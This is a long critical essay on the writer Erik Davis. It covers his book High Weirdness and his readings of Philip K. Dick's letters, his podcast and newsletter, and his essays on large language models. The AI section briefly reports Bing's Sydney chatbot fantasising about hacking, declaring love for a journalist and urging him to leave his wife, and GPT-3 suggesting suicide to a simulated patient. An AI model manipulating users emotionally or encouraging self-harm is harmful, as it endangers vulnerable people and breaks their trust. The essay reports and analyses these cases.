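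Davis wrote that Wilson often slipped into "delusions of reference" and confirmation bias, and that he had largely scripted his own experience. It interested Davis that Wilson knew this at the time and still kept receiving the messages. According to Grasso, the messages lost their hold on Wilson when the UFO researcher Jacques Vallée suggested to him that such phenomena were instruments of political control. This replaced one paranoid theory with another that Wilson found easier to live with.

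### Dick and the fish necklace

Davis's method is easiest to see in Dick's case, because Dick left dated letters. In February and March 1974, at home in Orange County, California, Dick had a series of visions that he later called 2-3-74. In the best-known version, a young woman delivers painkillers to him after dental surgery. She is wearing a gold fish necklace and tells him that the early Christians used this sign. He then remembers that they are both secret Christians, hiding from the Romans.

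Davis put Dick's accounts in chronological order. Dick's first letters about a "religious experience" describe a night-time display of abstract coloured images and do not mention a necklace. In a document dated 8 July 1974, he recalls being convinced in March that he was living in ancient Rome, in the "furtive Fish Sign days", but he still does not mention the delivery woman. She first appears on 23 September, in a letter to the novelist Ursula K. Le Guin. Dick admits there that he was mesmerised by her looks and asked about the necklace to keep her at the door. He says nothing unusual happened for hours. He guesses that the fish later caused a drop in GABA, a chemical in the brain, and that this released stored memories along with the images.

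The following March, Dick drew up a dated list of the main events and left out the necklace. A similar list from the summer of 1978 includes it. By the late seventies he had also changed the name of the whole episode from 3-74 to 2-3-74 to include February. In a speech he wrote in 1978, the gleaming fish hypnotises him and the revelation is instantaneous, but he no longer mentions the flirtation.

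Two of the scripts in the speech are easy to identify. Dick calls the experience *anamnesis*, Plato's word for recovering knowledge the soul already has, and says it happened "in the twinkling of an eye", a phrase from Paul's account of the resurrection. In his letter to Le Guin, he had used brain chemistry to explain the same delivery. Taves's approach accounts well for this. Latour's is more useful for explaining how the story then affected Dick, who associated Rome with Richard Nixon's government and himself with an underground resistance. For the remaining eight years of his life, he tried to work out what had happened, in novels and in his enormous private journal, the *Exegesis*, which Davis helped to edit for publication.

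Dick probably did not invent the woman, since his wife Tessa confirmed both the outline of the story and his reason for prolonging the conversation in a 2009 memoir. But he seems to have combined separate experiences into one and moved the cause to the beginning. Any reader can check this part of Davis's argument against the letters. It is much harder to say what would count for or against Davis's next step, a long comparison with the philosopher Giorgio Agamben's account of messianic time.

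Dick also said that he had received a message to take his small son to the doctor, who found a dangerous hernia. Scripts are less useful here, because they can explain why Dick thought the message came from God but not how he knew the boy needed a doctor. He may have half-noticed a symptom, as parents do.

### The weird and weird naturalism

Experiences like Dick's are hard to classify as either religion or psychosis, so Davis wanted another word for them. He had already traced the history of "weird" in a Boing Boing essay, *weird shit* (2014). The word comes from the Old English *wyrd*, meaning fate, which is why the witches in *Macbeth* are the weird sisters. Gothic novels strengthened its link with the supernatural, and from 1923 the pulp magazine *Weird Tales*, which published Lovecraft, made it the name of a genre.

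Davis distinguishes three present-day senses of the weird, which he later set out on his website, Techgnosis, and applied to AI. The weird can be a macabre or bizarre style of story or image, as in weird fiction. It can be a social position, that of the weirdo. It can also be a feature of reality that is anomalous or strongly counter-intuitive but does not require a supernatural explanation, and his example is quantum weirdness. Dick fits all three senses, since he wrote weird fiction, lived on the margins, and came to think that reality behaved like one of his own plots.

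The sense concerned with reality led Davis to what he called weird naturalism. He introduced the term to describe the McKenna brothers, who treated their visions as data about nature, however absurd the data looked. *The Weird Naturalism of the Brothers McKenna* (2017), which presents a journal article he had reworked from his thesis, applies the term to Terence's early unpublished manuscript *Crypto-Rap*. Davis holds a more cautious version of the brothers' view. He thinks that anomalous experiences deserve serious attention, and that people can take them seriously without believing in spirits or miracles. In *The Weirdness of Being*, a talk he gave in London in 2017, he went further and called the weird "a mode and category of being".

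This is a sensible rule for a historian, who would otherwise have to debunk his subjects' beliefs or adopt them. It is weaker as a claim about reality, and quantum physics does little to support it. Physicists find quantum behaviour strange, but anyone with the right equipment can reproduce it, and the theory predicts the results to many decimal places. Wilson, by contrast, kept noticing the number 23 because he was looking for it. The word "weird" captures how both feel, but it does not distinguish a strange fact about the world from a strange state of the observer, and Davis offers no way to tell them apart.

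### From thesis to book

The thesis is about 600 pages long and the book 550, and both cover the three men in the same order. The most detailed comparison comes from a reader called bukvich in *High Weirdness by text* (2019), a discussion on the forum MetaFilter. He thought the best part of the thesis was a 62-page chapter on how LSD, DMT, mescaline and psilocybin entered American spiritual life, and he could find no recognisable trace of it in the book. He also noticed that Davis added a passage near the end of the book saying he is not trying to convince readers that any particular force or agency links the three cases. Bukvich concluded that Davis "isn't making any claims whatsoever". This is unfair to the work on Dick's letters, where Davis makes quite specific claims, but readers looking for a general theory will understand the complaint. Another user pointed out that Davis misspells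 Colombia as "Columbia" throughout the book, and bukvich then counted 22 cases in the thesis.

The figures Davis named in 2015 included John Lilly, a scientist who believed that a solid-state intelligence was contacting him while he was using ketamine, but Lilly has no chapter of his own in the thesis or the book. The book closes with a chapter on how the three men's ideas passed into internet culture, including the "meme magic" of the alt-right. None of the thesis chapter titles reproduced by The Teeming Brain is similar. Davis also divided the book's chapters into entries of four or five pages and invited readers to skip around. Sawyers thought this made an intimidating book far more accessible than it looks.

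### Did Davis indulge his subjects?

Scholars of esotericism and psychedelics praised *High Weirdness*. Devenot called it "an intellectual tour de force" and one of two books that defined a field. On the publisher's page, the critic Victoria Nelson calls it a milestone in esoteric studies, and Kripal hopes it will land on every lap "like a glowing UFO". Kripal was on the thesis committee, so his praise is not independent.

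The sharpest criticism of the theory came in a review of *High Weirdness* in *Leonardo*, a journal of art and science. The reviewer admired the historical chapters but found the introduction "overlong, rambling" and thought that Davis had scattered Latour's concepts through the book without connecting them, leaving readers to work out how the theories formed a single method. The objection is reasonable, because Taves, James and Latour each help with a particular problem, but Davis seldom explains which of them should prevail when they conflict.

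Devenot objected to Davis's explanation for choosing three men. Davis had suggested that white male privilege might have given them the confidence to risk madness and then publish an account of it. Devenot replied that Adelle Davis and Thelma Moss, both working mothers, had taken the same risk and described it in mass-market paperbacks in the 1960s. On this view, women had the confidence too, but later historians forgot them. The two examples are enough to refute the argument about confidence. Erik Davis would have done better to justify his choice by how closely the three cases resemble each other.

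Peter Berard, a historian and socialist organiser, gave the book one star in *Berard Reviews "High Weirdness"*, but called it "really good" and one of the best books he read that year. He objects to Davis's attitude to materialists. He says Davis broadly implies that academics avoid the weird because they are afraid of having their minds blown. Berard answers that it takes more courage to believe that we die and rot than to believe in a magical universe with human consciousness at its centre. He also suspects that some of the philosophical questioning of what "real" means is a way to keep a childhood hope alive. He would prefer to test weird ideas against ordinary reality and see which survive.

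Davis can answer much of this from the case studies. He names Wilson's errors in reasoning and shows Dick improving his story over several years. Berard found him harder on Dick than on McKenna and Wilson, whom Davis had known personally, and wondered whether the huge task of helping to edit the *Exegesis* had left him frustrated with its author. Dreamflesh's *high weirdness*, a favourable review, credits him with giving mental illness a place in all three stories rather than protecting his subjects by drawing a firm line between vision and madness.

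The charge is hardest to dismiss in the case of La Chorrera, where the brothers ran something like an experiment. They predicted that a physical object would change, and it did not. The historian of esotericism Wouter Hanegraaff had treated the project as essentially delusional. Davis, in Devenot's summary, replies that Dennis's diagram accurately depicts how a high dose of such drugs feels. That may well be true, but Dennis had offered the diagram as a way to make the stone. By judging it as a description of experience, Davis lets a failed prediction count as a success of another kind, which he did not do for Wilson or Dick. Berard's proposed test would therefore have improved this chapter, and Davis would have lost little by applying it, since the experience is just as interesting if the theory is wrong.

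In 2024 the MIT Press published *Blotter: The Untold Story of an Acid Medium*, Davis's history of the illustrated sheets of absorbent paper that carry doses of LSD. He drew heavily on the collection of Mark McCloud, a San Francisco artist who has preserved thousands of them.

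## Expanding Mind, Burning Shore and his writing on AI

### Expanding Mind

Davis expected his doctorate to leave him little energy for journalism, so in 2010, the year he entered Rice, he started a podcast. He had always wanted a late-night show on ordinary radio but, as he recalled in *Still Expanding Those Minds* (2026), an issue of his newsletter, he settled for the Progressive Radio Network, an online station founded by the New York talk-radio host Gary Null. It gave him a weekday afternoon slot and streamed the show live. His co-host, Maja D'Aoust, nicknamed the "white witch of Los Angeles", phoned in from that city, and Davis from an office on the Rice campus.

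Each show lasted an hour, with little editing. Davis opened with an improvised monologue while the guest waited on the line. He thought of the show as conversation rather than interviewing, but he prepared carefully and read his guests' books. The sound was poor for years, and a couple of times he had to pretend he could make out what a guest was saying. He hosted the second half of the run alone.

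He called the show's subject "the cultures of consciousness". His guests included the comics writer Alan Moore, the critic Greg Tate and the electronic musician Pauline Anna Strom, along with magicians, Buddhist teachers, programmers and New Age channelers. Davis describes his approach as "learned but deeply sympathetic". He had treated the technopagans in much the same way, and the drawback was similar, since a host has little chance to check a channeler's claims during a friendly, hour-long live interview. The show never had a large audience, and Davis did not try to promote it or earn money from it. But Phil Ford and JF Martel, who appeared in 2015, went on to make the podcast *Weird Studies*, and Davis believes he helped inspire them.

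In October 2025 someone at the network erased every episode from Podbean, the service that hosted them, without warning Davis. When he called to ask why, the man who answered hung up. Davis had copies of the early years, and two colleagues helped him collect the rest from other streaming platforms. By July 2026 the archive was on YouTube, except for about half a dozen episodes that are permanently lost. It included a year of early shows that had never been on Podbean.

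### Burning Shore

Davis launched Burning Shore in 2020 on Substack, a platform for free and paid email newsletters. The newsletter's tagline is "Consciousness Culture from a California perspective". A typical issue has an essay followed by reviews, recommendations and notices of his talks and courses. Issues don't follow a fixed schedule.

Davis has changed his mind about paid subscriptions. In 2021 he asked readers to consider a paid subscription or a tip. In 2023 he took only tips, to avoid what he called in *Techgnostic Times* "the stress of the hamster wheel". By March 2026 he was offering paid subscriptions again, though he still said that the best way to support him was to subscribe and forward his posts.

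In *January News & Notes*, a look back at the newsletter's first year, Davis called the "Erik Davis" of his writing "a kind of fantastic superhero identity", confident and good-humoured, while he himself often lived in "an existential haze". Writing steadied him, which helps to explain why he later took the spread of machine-written prose so personally.

### GPT-3 as an oracle

Davis's first long piece on large language models (LLMs) was a 2021 review of *Pharmako-AI* (2020). LLMs are AI systems that learn from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next in a sequence. K Allado-McDowell, who had founded an arts programme at Google AI, wrote the book with OpenAI's GPT-3. Every day for about two weeks, they gave the model a passage, let it continue, and pruned and steered the results into a chapter. Allado-McDowell's words are in bold, and GPT-3's text often runs for pages without interruption.

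Davis noticed that GPT-3's abstract, repetitive and confident prose resembled New Age channeled literature, in which a spirit supposedly dictates to a human author. Allado-McDowell preferred to compare the model to an oracle, and Davis adopted the idea. Someone who consults the *I Ching* gets a text by chance and works out what it means for them, which can be useful even if no spirit sent it. Davis thought people could read GPT-3 the same way without treating it as a god.

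This suits *Pharmako-AI*, where it matters little whether a sentence about fractals is true. It is less suitable for the facts and advice that most people came to use chatbots for. Davis knew about the danger. He mentioned a trial in which GPT-3, tested as a medical chatbot, suggested suicide to a simulated patient, and he wrote that the model "does not know how the world works".

Davis also tried it himself, asking for an essay on free speech. The result read like a bluffing student's term paper until it suddenly turned into a rant about copyright, with the refrain "Nobody owns words!" For a moment he felt that somebody was there. He had been describing this reaction in other people since the 1990s and, to his credit, reported it in himself.

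Two years later, Davis remembered the book as the source of his alarm about AI, and dated the alarm to late 2022. But he wrote the review well before then, and its tone is mostly excited. He ends it by calling for "robust posthuman interactions" with AI, as well as with animals, plants and oracles. Davis seems to have remembered the interval as shorter than it was, a smaller example of the tidying he had found in Philip K. Dick's letters.

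### "AI EEEEEEE!!!"

Davis expressed his alarm about AI in *AI EEEEEEE!!!* (April 2023), published a few weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. He wrote that he had long suspected that talk of AI catastrophe was Silicon Valley hype, but that he was now "officially Freaked As Fuck". He compared the feeling to the start of a drug trip that will be much stronger than expected. The post applies to AI the three senses of the weird from *High Weirdness*: a kind of story, a kind of person and a feature of reality.

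One of the stories is about the golem, the clay servant of Jewish legend. Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, critics of the technology industry, had used the name for generative AI in a talk. Davis thought they had left out the best part, which is that in many versions holy names on the golem's forehead bring it to life, so it too runs on language. In one version, Rabbi Loew tells the golem to fetch water and wakes the next morning to a flood, because it does not know when to stop. Davis saw this story as the origin of the "paperclip problem", a thought experiment in which an AI told to make paperclips turns everything it can reach into paperclips. He argued that people were already using such stories to understand the technology, and that the stories could mislead them.

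His example was Sydney, the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine. In February 2023 the New York Times journalist Kevin Roose asked it about its "shadow self". It produced fantasies of hacking computers, declared its love for him and urged him to leave his wife. Davis adopted the explanation of Roose's colleague Ezra Klein, that humans have written many stories about sinister AIs and the system continued one because Roose's questions resembled its beginning. Davis concluded that a chatbot is "a master of genre" that simulates the character its user seems to want, so a user who presses it for its secret motives will get a scene about them. Some computer scientists had proposed asking chatbots to explain their reasoning as a safety measure, but Davis thought this would only produce "more performed speech".

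This is the best argument in the post, and it improves on the 2021 review. Allado-McDowell had given GPT-3 mystical passages to continue, so it's not surprising that the results read like channeling. The argument is also a good reason to distrust a chatbot's confessions. It does not prove that there is nothing behind them, and Davis did not always think there was nothing. A few paragraphs later he wrote that "something abstract and alien" would be growing behind the mask, with goals that were increasingly hard to make out. The two passages are compatible if he meant only that conversation is a bad way to find such goals. Researchers can also look for them by watching what a system does when it has a task and tools, or by examining the activity inside it.

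### Altman, the Singularity and the brakes

The second sense of the weird, the weirdo, covered both the characters chatbots would play and the people building them. Davis described a Bay Area culture of psychedelics, polyamory, Burning Man, strict utilitarian reasoning and belief in the Singularity. He admitted that nobody could say how this culture shaped the technology, but he did not want people who thought the outcome inevitable to be in charge of it.

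His main target was Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. In an essay on the merging of humans and machines, Altman had guessed that people would either be the "biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade away, or find a way to merge with it successfully. Davis objected to the assumption that these were the only possibilities. He was struck by a footnote in which Altman said he could remember having an attention span, and that his friends' children did not know they should miss theirs. Davis noted that Altman ran one of the most powerful companies in the field, yet wrote about this damage as if he could do nothing about it. Davis returned to the old link between "weird" and fate, and quoted *Beowulf* on how fate often spares a man whose courage holds.

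The footnote supports the charge of passivity better than the essay does. Altman wrote the essay in 2017, more than five years earlier, and ended it by asking the world to take the matter more seriously and coordinate, which a complete fatalist would not do. Davis's historical comparison was weaker still. He likened believers in the Singularity to James Watt, Ronald Reagan's first interior secretary, who supposedly saw no point in conservation because the rapture was near. Watt told Congress in 1981 that he did not know how many generations would come before the Lord returned, but he added that the country had to leave resources for those generations.

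Davis was baffled that the people in charge of AI development did not "slam on the brakes" and let everyone else absorb it at "a normal mammal pace". He suggested that the risk might be part of the thrill. As evidence, he said that almost half of AI developers saw at least a ten per cent chance that AI would kill everyone but kept working on it.

He gave no source, but the number matches a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, in which 48 per cent of respondents put at least a ten per cent chance on an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction. The median answer was five per cent. The respondents were researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, many of them academics, and only about 17 per cent of those contacted replied. Davis therefore had the figure roughly right, but it describes a sample of researchers rather than the people building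 chatbots in San Francisco, and it doesn't show why those people do their jobs.

Companies may also keep going for a simpler reason than thrill-seeking. A company may expect that if it stopped alone, its competitors would carry on, the world would be no safer, and its own influence would shrink. Davis called the field a race but did not discuss this problem. His wish for a slowdown was reasonable, but he did not say who should stop first, for how long, or who would check that the others had stopped.

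### The quarrel with the "stochastic parrot" critics

Davis also disagreed with people who thought the alarm overdone. The linguist Emily M. Bender and her co-authors had introduced the phrase "stochastic parrot" in 2021 for a system that strings words together by probability, without reference to meaning. Critics who used the phrase warned that anyone who took a chatbot for an oracle or a person was falling for marketing. Davis agreed that there was a lot of hype and that designers would exploit people's "latent animism". But he thought the critics had too flattering a picture of human beings. He had learned from French theory that language is already "alien, machinic, and nonhuman", and that it passes through speakers who believe they control it. He added that the critics' warnings had no chance of stopping what was coming.

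The objection about human language has some force, because if much of what people say is also borrowed and predictable, prediction alone cannot separate them from machines. But it doesn't follow that the machines understand anything, and Davis himself said of GPT-3 in 2021 that putting language together is different from knowing the world. His remark that the warnings would fail resembles his 1995 answer to sceptics about enchanted computers and has the same fault, because a warning can be correct even if nobody heeds it.

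Davis did not fully accept the opposite view either. Altman had posted "i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u". Davis had "much sympathy" for the theory that brains work by prediction, but he thought Altman was leaving out consciousness. He wrote that a statistical parrot that is awake differs greatly from one that is not. Neither he nor Altman explained how to tell which kind a given machine is.

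### Opacity

Davis illustrated the third sense of the weird, as a feature of reality, with the difficulty of explaining what LLMs do. He wrote that their basic operation is easy to understand but their output is unpredictable, and that when it is strange, the builders "don't even pretend" that they can explain all the mechanisms behind it. He called "emergence", the usual word for surprising new abilities, a "band-aid for WTF". In the replies to his AI writing, he connected this with his earlier idea, saying that because nobody can trace the exact steps behind an answer, deciding to follow it is a little like following an oracle.

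Interpretability research, which studies this problem, has partly confirmed his view. Researchers can now link some patterns of activity inside a model to particular concepts and trace some of the steps that lead to an answer, but these methods cover only part of what happens in a large model.

Davis was therefore right that full explanations were missing, and they still are. But opacity has turned out to be a matter of degree, and better instruments reduce it. It is a poor example of weirdness as a property of reality because it describes what people know about a machine at a given time, and the machine does not change when they learn more.

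### Weirder or blander?

Two weeks later, in *The Weird and the Banal* (April 2023), Davis took up an objection that had been troubling him. He still expected AI to make life much stranger, but he wrote that a lot of AI was not weird at all. Predictive policing software repeats the biases in its data. LLMs shuffle "a gargantuan deck of cards that already exists" and might produce masses of mediocre job applications, student essays and film scripts. The card image describes the ChatGPT of that spring better than it describes later systems, which have produced original results, but the worry about mediocre text has lasted.

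Davis thought the weird and the banal were always tied together, because commerce soon turns anything strange into a product. "Keep Austin Weird" was his example of a slogan that fails as soon as anybody says it. A college librarian, Red Wassenich, came up with it in 2000, and an alliance of local businesses adopted it later. Davis credited the slogan to the alliance, and took this as a sign that the bohemians had been part of the marketing from the start. The actual history still shows commerce absorbing the weird, but it suggests that the weirdness came first.

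He also distinguished between weirdness as a passive reaction when familiar categories stop working and weirdness as an active way of living that involves risk, improvisation and nonsense. He wanted to defend the active kind, and thought it important to get recommendations for music, restaurants and films from human beings. He left open the main question of whether AI would widen or close off the range of what people can do and become.

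Separating the text from its effects resolves part of the paradox. A chatbot's prose can be dull and agreeable and still have strange effects, such as making someone fall in love with the chatbot. In *Alembic Offerings* in March 2026, Davis recommended an article by Jules Evans about a middle-aged British psychiatrist who became mystically obsessed with AI, wrote a great deal of "metaphysical slop", and perhaps healed himself in the process. Davis liked the article because it focused on one person, which his own writing on AI seldom does.

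### TechGnosis in the training data

In autumn 2023, a friend asked Davis how he felt about finding *TechGnosis* in Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 mostly pirated books that Meta and others had used to train AI models. Several well-known authors were suing Meta. Davis wrote in *Techgnostic Times* that he was "more ironically resigned than aggrieved".

Davis felt that he could not "in good conscience" join the complaint, because he had been a pirate himself. He had downloaded large collections of books on esotericism, Buddhism, critical theory and stage magic, many of them under copyright, and had depended on such material for his work as an independent scholar. He had grown up on punk collage and hip-hop sampling, and believed that archives should be open. He still mourned OiNK, a music-sharing site that closed in 2007.

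This is honest, but it only settles whether Davis himself may complain. Many of the other authors in Books3 had never pirated anything. He acknowledged a "huge distinction" between a man filling his hard drives and a corporation consuming the work of a whole profession, but he barely developed it. A person can reasonably approve of Davis copying books to read them and write his own, yet object to companies copying them to build commercial products that can imitate the authors.

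The discovery also spoiled a joke Davis used to make when he despaired of finding readers, that he was at least leaving something for a future robot historian to chew on. Years before, he had reviewed *War in the Age of Intelligent Machines*, in which the philosopher Manuel DeLanda writes as though he were a "robot historian". Now Davis was correcting and tagging hundreds of old articles for his website, and he suspected that their main use might be as training data. He finished the job anyway and announced the rebuilt archive in a newsletter issue with the same title as DeLanda's book.

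### "Existential"

Davis kept following AI after 2023, though mostly in shorter pieces and conversation. In 2024 Douglas Rushkoff interviewed him about AI and weirdness for the podcast *Team Human*. A reader suggested that he write about Truth Terminal, a chatbot whose posts about a mock religion helped inflate the price of a cryptocurrency that year. Davis replied that it was "so darkside Techgnosis I barely know where to begin" and that he was working on another piece.

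His most substantial later essay on the subject is *Existential* (June 2026). It begins with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2002 definition of an existential risk as one that could end humanity or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Davis was interested in the second half of the definition. To say that humanity has lost its potential, one needs some idea of what that potential was. He cited a Guardian columnist who had called cosmetic surgery an "existential threat" to acting, because stiffened faces cannot show small emotions, and asked who decides which losses count. Romances with chatbots, the end of the student essay and the editing of embryos might all qualify.

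He then turned to Giovanni Pico della Mirandola, a Renaissance philosopher whom some transhumanists like to quote. In Pico's account, God gave Adam no fixed nature and left him to shape his own. Davis agreed that humans make themselves, but said that for most of history they had done so through art, religion, ethics and sport. Technology companies, he argued, were now taking over that role, and every device or treatment they sold embodied one idea of what a human is and shut out others.

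Davis is right that Bostrom's definition depends on a view of what makes human life valuable, and that people who discuss existential risk often leave that view unstated. But he stretches the term too far, because Bostrom meant global and permanent losses, and bad acting doesn't qualify. The other half of the definition, which covers extinction, needs no theory of human nature, since people who disagree about what humans are for can still agree that an engineered plague should not kill everyone. Davis also wrote that the specific risks and their remedies were connected to the larger question, yet he discussed no remedies and did not repeat his wish that developers would slow down.

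The essay is better on San Francisco. Davis described people there who spent every waking hour at their screens with teams of AI agents, hoping to get rich. According to the San Francisco Chronicle, AI companies had taken almost half of the city's billboard advertising. The typical billboard had a few words in heavy type on a plain background, which most passers-by could not understand. Late one night Davis realised that the billboards reminded him of *They Live*, John Carpenter's 1988 film in which special glasses reveal aliens' commands hidden in ordinary advertisements. He conceded that the comparison was imperfect, because Carpenter's aliens address the public and the billboards address investors and other companies. Davis made this small observation by looking at the city around him, as he used to do for the Voice.

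Davis had meant to end with the existentialist writers he read when young and what they might offer now. He gave up, telling readers that an LLM could produce "a reasonable facsimile" and that he "didn't have the heart" to do it by hand. He said that after forty years of writing, he no longer knew what it meant to go on. Substack was filling with machine-written text, and he felt "a rupture in the pact between writer and reader". He had considered suspending the newsletter, but decided to let its form "unravel" into shorter reviews and longer gaps. He might also write another book or some poetry.

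Davis had once been much more relaxed about this. In a reply to a reader of his earlier AI writing, he had imagined using GPT to suggest titles and even first drafts, which he would revise as he revised his own. He said most of the art in his work came during rewriting, and that a "plausible but not excellent" imitation might push him to be more creative. By 2026 such imitations were everywhere, and he found them discouraging.

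Davis kept writing the newsletter. In the July 2026 issue about the podcast archive, he also reported on a visit to the Mormon temple in San Diego, which had briefly opened to the public after a renovation. He toured it in plastic shoe covers with a large group and put his head between the mirrors that face each other in the marriage rooms. He worked out that the room representing heaven felt so remote from the world because its frosted windows let in daylight but hid the motorway outside. An LLM could have written something close to the essay on existentialism that he abandoned in June, but this report depended on his going to the temple. Techgnosis lists at least four issues since then, the newest called "Not Knowing".
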